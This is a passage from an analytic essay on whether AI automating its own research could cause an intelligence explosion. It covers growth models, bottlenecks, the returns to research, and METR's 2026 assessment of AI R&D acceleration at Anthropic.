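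His analysis also implies that an explosion would be hard to recognise while it was happening. If monthly growth went from 10% to 20% to 30% and kept rising by ten percentage points a month, there would never be a singularity, although the early figures would look like the start of one. No finite run of measurements can settle whether capability will become infinite, because that depends on what happens at levels of capability that no machine has reached.

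Some measures can become infinite without anything dramatic happening. As a program's accuracy approaches 100%, the average time between its mistakes grows without limit. Ord thinks METR's "time horizon" is somewhat similar. It measures how long a task would take a skilled person if a model can complete it with a 50% success rate. A model with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task METR uses, but it could still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

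### Bottlenecks

A bottleneck is an input or step that limits a whole process because nobody can speed it up. Suppose a research project takes 100 days and AI can do 90 days of the work. If AI does its part ten times as fast, the project takes 19 days. Even if AI does its part instantly, the project still takes ten days, so AI can make it at most ten times as fast. Thorstad takes this point from the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, and argues that a single bottleneck may be enough to delay recursive self-improvement.

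In Aghion, Jones and Jones's model, production consists of many tasks, and machines gradually take over more of them. If the tasks are complements, more of one does little to make up for a shortage of another. Automated tasks then become cheap and plentiful, while the tasks left to people limit total output. Economists call this a Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who observed that playing a string quartet takes as many musicians and as much time as it did when the piece was written.

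Tadepalli applies the model to AI research. If AI can do a share α of research tasks, then even with unlimited artificial labour, research output can't exceed that of the human staff alone by more than a factor of

(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is 0, there is no substitution, and automating nine-tenths of the tasks limits the gain to tenfold. With the value of 0.61 that Tadepalli uses, the limit is about 370-fold. The tenfold limit is therefore the strictest case, which applies when every task is needed in a fixed amount. The higher limit is also hard to reach, since by the same formulas artificial labour worth a hundred times the human staff would raise research output only about 68 times.

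The limit also moves as AI learns new tasks. When σ is 0, raising the automated share from 90% to 99% raises the limit from 10 to 100. Tadepalli therefore separates capability, which he defines as the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, which is the output of each chip on those tasks. If efficiency improves alone, the tasks left to people become the bottleneck. If capability improves alone, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks. A sustained explosion needs both

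λη > β and λμ > (1 − σ)β

where η is the percentage rise in efficiency for each 1% rise in the level of AI technology, and μ is the percentage fall in the share of tasks that only people can do.

In this model, AI progress can explode even if AI never automates all of AI research, as long as the human share of the work shrinks fast enough. When Tadepalli draws the unknown values at random from ranges that fit recent data, both conditions hold in 49% of cases, so past trends don't settle whether an explosion will happen.

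Cunningham and colleagues show how feedback can cause a "growth spurt" that soon ends. Suppose that training a model requires two processes, each using half the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminates the computation for that process, training still needs half as much as before, and the spurt ends. Other improvements have low limits. For example, a program that uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where people can easily check the result. This fits the shadow evaluations, in which the agents were good at engineering but had poor research judgement.

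They also raise the possibility of an explosion in narrow abilities, in which AI systems become superb at optimising algorithms, and so at improving themselves, without improving as much at most other work. This would threaten people less than the explosion Bostrom describes, because a machine that trains models cheaply may still be unable to run a factory or persuade government officials. But some dangerous skills, such as breaking into computers, could also improve quickly, because success at them is easy to check, as it is with optimising algorithms.

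### Can researchers replace computing power?

AI researchers test their ideas by running experiments on chips. If the number of artificial researchers grew a hundredfold while the number of chips stayed the same, most of the researchers might spend their time waiting for chips. Economists disagree about whether research labour can replace computing power, and the answer could determine whether a software explosion is possible.

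The elasticity of substitution is again a convenient way to state the disagreement. Suppose that labour and computing power are equally important at the start and that only labour increases:

| Elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power | Research output with 100 times the labour | Research output with 10,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 100 times |
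| 2 | 30 times | 2,550 times |

Below 1, extra labour soon becomes almost useless. Above 1, research can grow without limit on the same chips.

There are arguments for both possibilities. More researchers can choose better experiments, test ideas on smaller models and learn more from each result. But a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one, in which case experiments have to grow with the models. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the elasticity from how companies responded to changes in relative prices. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. Data quality is one problem, and it is also unclear whether larger training runs require larger experiments.

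A company could find out more by giving its teams random amounts of labour and computing power, though this would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a much cheaper method: asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Without better evidence, a confident forecast in either direction is premature. Tadepalli's 49% doesn't resolve the dispute, because he deliberately leaves out bottlenecks in experiments and training. If computing power for experiments turns out to be irreplaceable, his figure is too high.

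Outside AI research, the input that can't be replaced is often time. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) simulates agents that improve by testing one hypothesis after another. A more intelligent agent is more likely to pick the best available hypothesis rather than a random one, but its tests take as long as any other agent's. An agent that picks the best hypothesis 90% of the time can be at most nine times as fast as one that does so 10% of the time, and in the simulations it was 1.8 to 8.9 times as fast. An agent that always chose the best hypothesis needed 902 units of time when tests were slow and 9.4 when they were a hundred times faster.

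The limit follows from Luuk's definition of intelligence. His agents can't invent a quicker test, run a thousand tests at once or find the answer in old data, all of which real laboratories do. But intelligence can't remove all the waiting when researchers grow cells or follow patients. The simulation therefore gives Jebari and Lundborg some support on physical techne but much less on software, and Luuk accepts that the limit is weaker in purely digital work.

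### Thorstad's general case against an explosion

Thorstad has three arguments against an intelligence explosion besides bottlenecks and falling research productivity. The first is about the burden of proof. Believers expect rapid growth to continue while intelligence rises by several orders of magnitude. Thorstad considers this an extraordinary claim, so they need strong evidence that this growth will happen, not just that physics allows it.

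Thorstad draws a warning from the history of the world's population, which grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted population data with a curve that reached infinity in 2026. Growth then slowed, and the United Nations projections that Thorstad cites show the population levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

The same history also offers believers some support. Ord describes research by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the last million years the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size. The accelerating curve eventually stopped fitting, but it had fitted reasonably well while humanity grew many thousandfold. Sustained accelerating growth therefore has at least one precedent, although population took hundreds of thousands of years to do what Bostrom expects intelligence to do in months.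 Thorstad is right to put the burden of proof on people who predict growth through many orders of magnitude, but those who predict only one or two need less evidence.

Thorstad also points to physical limits. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, denser circuits overheat, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. These are strong reasons to doubt that hardware can keep improving at its old pace. They apply less to a software explosion, which would run on existing chips. The human brain uses only about 20 watts, so heat and energy can't rule out machines of human ability. Nobody knows how far machines could surpass human ability within the limits of physics.

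Thorstad's last argument is that performance rises more slowly than computing power. In 2022 Neil Thompson and his colleagues studied chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and the modelling of oil reserves. In each field, computing power had grown exponentially, but performance had improved only linearly. Thorstad infers that exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow faster than exponentially.

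Whether improvement is linear or exponential depends partly on the choice of scale, as Ord explains for chess. Elo ratings are logarithmic, so a program that gains 40 points every year improves linearly in Elo, while its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by 26% a year. Nothing about chess makes either scale the true measure of ability.

Thorstad invites his opponents to name a plausible measure that does rise exponentially. METR's time horizon is now a candidate, since Tadepalli reports that it has doubled every four to seven months. But if a program goes from one mistake in every 100 steps to one in every 1,000, it can work ten times as long between mistakes while its accuracy rises only from 99% to 99.9%. The choice of scale can usually make progress look either explosive or modest. What matters for recursive self-improvement is how much each improvement in AI speeds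 up AI research, which a chess rating doesn't measure.

Thorstad's argument succeeds against Bostrom and Chalmers, who did not show that growth would stay explosive for long enough. It is much less useful as a forecast. Bottlenecks and physical limits imply that growth will slow at some point, but he can't say whether that will happen before or after machines surpass people.

### A burst that ends

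AI might be dangerous even if its growth soon slows. Ord imagines that AI makes research ten times as fast but otherwise leaves the curve of progress unchanged. Humanity would then make a decade of progress every year. A process speeds up just as much if AI does nine-tenths of it instantly and people do the rest as slowly as before. So a bottleneck that prevents an explosion can still allow a very dangerous burst of progress.

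Ord gives several reasons to fear such speed. Capabilities could advance faster than safety research and deliberation inside AI companies. Larger jumps between successive models would give society less chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful models do. A company a few months ahead of its rivals would have a much larger lead in capability, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

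Thorstad accepts that a case for existential risk does not require an intelligence explosion, but he thinks the case is harder to make without one. If powerful machines arrive more slowly, rivals and governments have time to respond, so no single system is likely to dominate the world. Weaker machines may be unable to destroy humanity. He notes that even deliberate use of every existing nuclear weapon would probably fall far short of an existential catastrophe. If the danger is distant, safety work on today's systems may be useless by the time the danger arrives.

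A burst of progress at ten times the normal speed within the next few years would largely answer the points about time and urgency, but not the point about power, because a machine that improves quickly may still stop improving before it can threaten everyone. How far it gets depends on how long the burst lasts. Three months would bring two and a half years of progress, which companies and governments could probably absorb, while three years would bring thirty years of progress.

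## Estimates of the returns to research

How long a burst of AI progress lasts depends on the returns to research, meaning how much AI improves for a given increase in research effort. Some estimates for AI software are high enough that progress could keep accelerating without more people or chips, while others are too low. Progress in older industries has needed more and more researchers, but this is weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion than it seems.

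### More researchers for the same progress

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, define research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. They estimate the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. In their best-known case, the computer chip, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a steady growth rate of 35% a year according to the American Economic Association's *A dearth of ideas* (2020). Keeping up that pace took eighteen times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971, so research productivity fell by a factor of eighteen.

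Thorstad gives two more examples. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, yet growth in crop yields slowed by 15%, so productivity in crop research fell by almost half. The figures for drugs probably exaggerate the shortage of ideas, because regulators also began to demand longer and more expensive trials.

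Some economists dispute the general pattern. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* describes a study by Teresa Fort and her coauthors, who used more than forty years of data on companies' research spending, patents and growth. They found that companies get at least as many ideas per dollar as before and still turn them into growth about as well. But patents and company growth are loose measures of technical progress, since a patent may cover a trivial change and a company can grow by taking customers from a rival. Transistor counts are a much more direct measure, so the evidence from chips is hard to dismiss.

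The same case shows why falling productivity doesn't rule out an explosion. Between 1971 and 2014, research effort doubled about four times and transistor density about 21 times, or roughly five times for each doubling of effort. This ratio is a convenient measure of the return to research. In the standard growth model, it equals λ/β when growth is steady, so a return above 1 means that λ is greater than β. If transistors could have done the research, and twice the density had meant twice the effort, each doubling would have come sooner than the last, even though each required more work. Chips cannot design chips unaided, so we can learn little about AI from the figure of five alone.

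### How fast AI software improves

Researchers usually measure progress in AI software by its efficiency, which doubles when a program needs half as much computation to match an earlier result. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, collects estimates of how long a doubling takes, which range from 25 days for the computer game Dota to about 16 months for training image-recognition systems. For training language models, the research institute Epoch AI used data from 2012 to 2023 to estimate a doubling time of about eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The cost of running language models halved about every 3.6 months, but cheaper hardware and lower profit margins explain some of that decline.

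Eth and Davidson choose six months, a value between the two figures for language models. They compare this with growth in the number of human researchers and conclude that software is probably improving faster than research effort is growing, which puts the return above 1. Six months is a reasonable compromise, but it is a judgement rather than a statistical estimate. It may also be too cautious, because measures of efficiency leave out improvements that let a model do something new. Algorithms in general have a much weaker record. In one survey, close to half of the algorithm families had barely improved in efficiency on large problems for decades.

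Cunningham and colleagues list several other estimates. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that efficiency in the main stage of training grew 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest ones. Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that efficiency grows tenfold a year when later stages of training also count. Staff numbers at the leading AI companies have grown two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. Dividing the logarithm of efficiency growth by the logarithm of effort growth gives the return:

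| Estimate | Growth in efficiency per year | Return if effort triples every year | Return if effort doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, largest models | 2.5 times | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Epoch AI, data to 2023 | about 3 times (1.8 to 5.3) | 1.0 (0.5 to 1.5) | 1.6 (0.9 to 2.4) |
| Forethought | 4 times | 1.3 | 2.0 |
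| Ho, 2026 | 10 times | 2.1 | 3.3 |

A return of 1 lies well inside this range, so the data cannot show which side of the threshold AI research is on. The choice between the last two columns matters almost as much as the choice of row. Counting only people tends to make the return look high, because researchers also had far more chips for experiments each year.

### Whether more thinking can replace more chips

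A return above 1 is enough for a software explosion only if artificial researchers can make progress without a matching increase in computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied how four companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) combined human researchers and computing power between 2014 and 2024, when computation became much cheaper relative to wages. If the companies responded by using much more computation per employee, the two are probably good substitutes.

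With 27 annual observations, Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, well above the threshold of 1. This means that when wages rose by 1% relative to the price of computation, companies used about 2.6% more computation per employee.

They then changed one assumption, supposing that researchers need experiments on models nearly as large as the latest ones, and that these experiments cost more as models grow. Under this assumption, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless they can also run more large experiments.

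The two versions reach different results because one uses the price of a unit of computation and the other uses the price of a full-size experiment. In both, wages were a shrinking share of research costs. If computation becomes ten times cheaper while the largest models come to need a hundred times as much of it, a unit costs a tenth of what it did, but a full-size experiment costs ten times as much. A company that spends a growing share of its budget on an input that is getting cheaper seems to be using it in place of labour, whereas if the input is getting more expensive, the company apparently can't do without it.

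There is a good statistical reason to distrust the higher figure. If raw computation were the right measure, adjusting for model size shouldn't have changed the result, but it changed it completely. The lower figure, however, rests on weaker data. Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much computation each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. A later estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues is very different, with experiments taking 90% of OpenAI's research and development computation that year and final training runs 10%. An error in the ratio matters little if the true ratio stayed constant, but Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the lower figure could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over the decade.

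Whitfill and Wu show that if the elasticity is below 1, an explosion requires each proportional improvement in software to make the next one easier to find. If that condition held, a fixed staff of human researchers could cause an explosion without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

Forethought suggests that better algorithms could ease the bottleneck by reducing the compute each experiment needs, so that the same chips can run more experiments. This doesn't help if experiments have to grow with the models, because each gain in efficiency then goes into making the newest model more powerful, and a full-size test takes as long as before.

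### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas argue that an intelligence explosion is unlikely. According to the economics blog Noahpinion, they show that each unit of AI progress has required more research spending than the one before, and they estimate a model in which ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This is useful evidence against the most extreme forecasts, in which each discovery makes the next one easier. It doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion, because ideas were also getting harder to find in semiconductors, where the return to research was about five.

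How quickly the resources needed for progress rise also depends on the unit of progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, combines many benchmarks into one score per model. Cunningham and colleagues use figures in which each further point takes about 17% more computation than the last, if software stays the same. One would therefore expect each point to take steadily more resources even if researchers remained as productive as ever.

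Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the feedback sustains itself if one more ECI point raises research effort by more than about 15%. They take the return to research as 1, because efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled every year. A 1% rise in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to a model's ECI, and that gain must raise research effort by more than 1%, which is equivalent to the 15% for a full point.

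Cunningham and colleagues then estimate how much each point has raised productivity so far. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for experienced engineers. Anthropic staff later reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, whereas reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain over the same 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, though they appear to be getting stronger.

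The true figure for those 16 points may well be lower than 9%. Staff reported the fourfold gain themselves, and they were describing a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. In METR's survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2% to 4% a point. People are also just one input to research. If salaries make up a third of its cost and the inputs combine in the simplest way economists assume, even a real fourfold gain in people's productivity raises total research effort by only about 3% a point. The feedback would then need to be about five times as strong. Naam's *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* estimates the shortfall at roughly five to ten times.

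But 9% is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful to researchers. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, each of those points was worth about 19%, which is above the threshold. The threshold could also be too high. With Ho's tenfold growth in efficiency and a tripling of effort, the return is 2.1 and a point needs to be worth only about 7%. Effort may now be growing much faster than threefold, though. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. If effort is also growing tenfold, the return falls to 1.

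Cunningham and colleagues also describe a method that doesn't rely on surveys. Older data on the trade-off between a better model and more copies of a weaker one suggest that an extra ECI point is worth about as much as 16% to 35% more copies. How far this raises total research effort depends on the share of research spending that goes to running AI models. By their formula, a company would have to spend at least half of its research budget on running models to reach the 15% threshold. They found no data on the actual share, which they think is probably still low, but it could be rising quickly if OpenAI's experience is typical.

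None of these calculations includes the money AI brings in. A better model attracts more revenue or investment, which pays for more chips, which help train an even better model. Cunningham and colleagues show that this second loop could sustain an acceleration when software feedback alone is too weak. They expect this loop to work more slowly because it has to pass through the rest of the economy.

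### Short records and steady trends

Modern language models have existed for less than ten years, and over most of that time research effort, computing power and efficiency all grew at fairly steady rates. When growth is steady, the ratio of λ to β can be estimated but neither number can be estimated by itself, so even an exact value for the return wouldn't show how quickly AI would improve. A return of 1.5 could mean that λ is 0.9 and β is 0.6, or that λ is 0.15 and β is 0.1. If the first doubling took six months, as in the earlier examples, capability would become infinite after about 32 months in the first case and after nearly fifteen years in the second.

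Because everything rose together, it is also hard to tell how much of the progress came from better ideas. Gundlach and colleagues found that efficiency improved faster for large models than for small ones, which suggests that some ideas help only with enough computing power. If so, researchers with a fixed stock of chips might soon find that new ideas no longer helped. Cunningham and colleagues mention another explanation that is more favorable to a software explosion. Researchers may have looked for ideas that suit large models because they knew that larger computers were coming, and with a fixed stock of chips they might have found different ones.

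The largest extrapolation is from human researchers to machines. To use historical data on human research to predict what machines will do, Cunningham and colleagues have to assume that AI systems' effort advances the field in the same way as people's. Companies that tripled their staff hired people with different ideas, so copies of a single model could be worth less than the historical return implies. More intelligent machines could also be worth much more, if they find ideas that no number of ordinary researchers would have found, but there is no past case from which to estimate this.

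## Records from inside AI companies

AI companies have better evidence about self-improvement than outsiders do, because they know how capable their unreleased models are and how they built them. Between August and October 2026, METR spent eleven weeks examining this evidence at Anthropic. In a report published that November, it concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably in large part because of AI. This is the most direct measurement so far of the feedback an intelligence explosion requires. But Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the public version of the report, and the best-known public index shows no similar speedup.

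### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers work done from 12 August to 29 October. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than they used to, how much of the change was due to AI, and whether anything was likely to hold back further progress. Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures for the computing power it used in training, and records of how its training methods had improved. METR also saw internal surveys, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and counts of code changes, and it interviewed about 15 employees.

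Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information that it considered too sensitive. It could also delete anything non-public from the published report, though METR could disclose any deletions and whether its findings depended on the deleted material. METR's findings did depend on deleted material, and Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

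Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free use of their models. Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time. It is hard to say which way that would bias Anthropic's data, since investors may like a company whose research is speeding up and regulators may not.

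### A steeper line

METR's main published measure is the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of Epoch's capabilities index. METR compared how many points a year Anthropic's models gained before and after October 2025 and found that the rate had risen by a factor of 1.9. Anthropic had therefore made about two years of progress, at its old pace, in one year. Other ways of doing the calculation give different answers:

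| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, with its newest unreleased models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Other companies' models included | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's own estimate when it released Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| METR's overall judgement, using the redacted evidence as well | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

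The confidence interval understates the full uncertainty because it assumes the method of analysis is correct. At 1.1, there would be almost no acceleration to explain. METR's staff also disagreed among themselves, and the last row gives the judgement of most of those who worked on the project.

Unreleased models account for part of the increase. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4. They finished training between July and October 2026. Infobae explains that METR's 1.9 is higher than the 1.7 for Haiku 5.5 because it includes new models that Anthropic had not released. However, Anthropic had already found a considerable acceleration before METR added the latest data.

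A more serious limitation is that the AECI consists of tasks whose results can be checked automatically or by another AI model. METR's conclusion explicitly covers only such well-specified tasks. Developers can train models most easily on tasks of this kind, and in the shadow evaluations, agents did much worse when nobody had defined what would count as an answer. Progress could therefore double in pace on the index while speeding up less in messier work. METR adds that the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects, so it could either overstate or understate the change.

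The baseline may also be too low, which would exaggerate any later speedup. METR gives reasons to think that Anthropic improved unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025. If Anthropic's normal pace was 25% higher than METR measured, the factor of 1.9 falls to about 1.5.

### How much of it is due to AI?

METR, which had Anthropic's figures, is confident that the computing power used to train the company's models did not start growing faster. This counts against the most obvious rival explanation for the acceleration, that Anthropic trained its newer models with much more computing power. Computing power for training had been growing all along, and steady growth would produce only steady progress.

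Outsiders could not have checked this. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model scored far above the previous trend. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that it might simply be larger than its predecessors, in which case progress would slow again once computing power returned to its trend. METR's finding, probably its firmest about causes, makes model size a much less likely explanation for the acceleration as a whole.

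Excluding one cause doesn't show that AI caused the acceleration, though. Anthropic might have hired better researchers, bought more chips for experiments or had a run of good ideas. METR accepts that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, but tentatively guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If this means 80% of the extra pace, AI alone would have raised the pace from 1 to about 1.7 (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Anthropic redacted the reasons for the estimate, so readers mostly have to trust METR's competence and independence.

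METR also compares Anthropic's pace of research in 2026 with its past pace, rather than with the pace it would have had in 2026 without AI. Ideas may have become harder to find since then. If the pace without AI would have dropped to 0.8 of its old level, a pace of 1.7 means that AI has more than doubled it. If a larger staff would instead have raised it to 1.2, AI has made research only about 1.4 times as fast.

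Anthropic told METR that AI mainly helps its researchers and makes few fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more. This makes the result easier to reconcile with the agents' failures in the shadow evaluations, because a researcher with good judgement can use an agent that has none if she chooses the question and notices when the agent goes wrong.

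### Twelve times as productive?

Anthropic's employees describe a much larger effect. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's best internal model reported being, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That was twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considers these answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the whole company. For example, an engineer who writes a program in an hour instead of a day may still wait a week for an experiment to finish.

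METR had made similar objections in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that a staff survey in the report provided little evidence about the level of risk (METR, 2026). The problems included the sample and the framing of the questions, and METR's earlier research had shown how badly calibrated such answers can be.

A productivity multiple can be interpreted in different ways. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes an earlier claim strictly, to mean that the company would be indifferent between keeping its AI and giving it up for staff who did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. The essay calls it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were that useful in spring 2026. Employees answering a poll may have meant something looser, such as how much longer their current tasks would take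 by hand, even though nobody would have attempted many of those tasks without AI.

Counting output avoids the problem of memory but can exaggerate productivity gains. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they once had, but calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because it measures quantity rather than quality. The title of a METR note puts Anthropic's "researcher uplift" at "plausibly >2x", well below eight or twelve.

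### Work that Claude leads, and OpenAI's research intern

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Unlike the AECI, which measures how good the resulting models are, this index measures who does the work. A company could hand a quarter of its work to machines and go no faster, if the machines took over routine tasks and people still had to do the tasks that limit the pace. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings.

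The index shows that AI's role is growing quickly, but extrapolating from it is risky. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that Benjamin Todd extended the trend and projected that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and that the research would be close to fully automated by the end of that year. A straight line through 1% and 26% reaches 51% in February 2027. An S-shaped curve through the same two points, which is how many new technologies spread, reaches about 92% on the same date. The last tenth of the work could take much longer than either suggests if it consists of the decisions that people find hardest to delegate.

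On 6 September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People direct the system and set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that over half of the successful agent tasks of four to eight hours had still needed human intervention. OpenAI is aiming for a full automated researcher by March 2028.

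OpenAI's claim about an intern describes a level of ability without giving a rate of improvement, so it neither confirms nor contradicts METR's doubling. It does make it less likely that Anthropic is unusual in using AI for research. Whether using AI this way makes a company much faster depends on how much of its research it can hand over to AI with clear instructions.

### From "not yet" to "about two"

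Anthropic's statements about how much AI speeds up its research changed during 2026, but the changes look larger than they were. In August, the company stated in its public risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR also read the private version, in which the central estimate was just below twofold, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the overall speed-up might plausibly be more than twofold. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold acceleration.

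"Less than two" was therefore true but misleading. METR said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

In September Anthropic still found no sustained doubling. Its document for Claude Opus 5.5, released that month, put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to thezvi. METR's estimate of about 1.9 is consistent with this, because the lower end of METR's confidence interval is also 1.5 and its data include models that finished training later.

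The word "doubling" receives so much attention because of a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's main set of safety commitments. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic wrote in its share sale documents that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

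She may be right, but METR's number alone isn't enough to show it. The policy refers to the fastest sustained rate in the past, and METR suspects that the period it used as a baseline was unusually slow. Measured against a faster baseline, the same recent progress could fall short of two. But the policy also counts progress that Anthropic expects, which makes the threshold easier to meet. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

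Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them by arguing that publishing what drives the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis. His defence is reasonable, but the details that would best support METR's conclusion are also the ones Anthropic has most reason to hide.

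### The public index

Epoch AI's public index shows less acceleration. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The record rose from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. If the whole industry had doubled its pace in October 2025, the record would have risen by nearly 30 points between those two models instead of 17.

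Epoch found an earlier acceleration, with the best score growing about 90% faster after April 2024 than in the preceding years. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so nearly all of it falls in this faster period. If Anthropic shared in the earlier increase, a doubling there would come on top of it.

In September, the technology writer Ramez Naam argued that no rise in the rate of progress was visible, in the same essay that estimated how far the feedback falls short. His case was strong on the public evidence. He had also tried to remove one source of exaggeration. A company may train its models harder for the benchmarks it uses itself, so that its internal index rises faster than an independent one. Forecasting AI Futures mentions that Naam therefore used a Claude model to convert Anthropic's internal score for Mythos Preview to the public scale.

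Naam wrote before METR published its report, and the two cases are partly about different things. He looked at what companies had released, while METR had data on models that Anthropic had not released. Epoch's record tracks the best model from any company, so a company that starts behind the leader can improve faster for a year without changing the record. If the record rises by 15 points a year and a company 10 points behind speeds up from 12 points a year to 24, the company will need more than a year to catch up, and its acceleration won't show in the record until then.

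Peter Wildeford, whom thezvi quotes, thinks the acceleration shows up only when unreleased models are counted. That seems too strong, since Anthropic's estimate was already 1.7 before METR added the newest ones. thezvi concedes that the released models alone can be read as showing a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate. A jump is hard to distinguish from a steeper slope when only a few models come after it.

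The steady public record is still some evidence against METR's explanation. If AI caused most of the speed-up at Anthropic, other leading companies with comparable models should be speeding up too, and the record should eventually show it. METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Perhaps the others have been slower to use AI in their research, or some of Anthropic's gain was a recovery from two slow years. The models Anthropic trained between July and October will help settle this once independent testers can score them. If Epoch's record continues at 14 to 16 points a year through 2027, Naam will have been right about more than the models published in 2026.

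### Cotra's tenfold researchers

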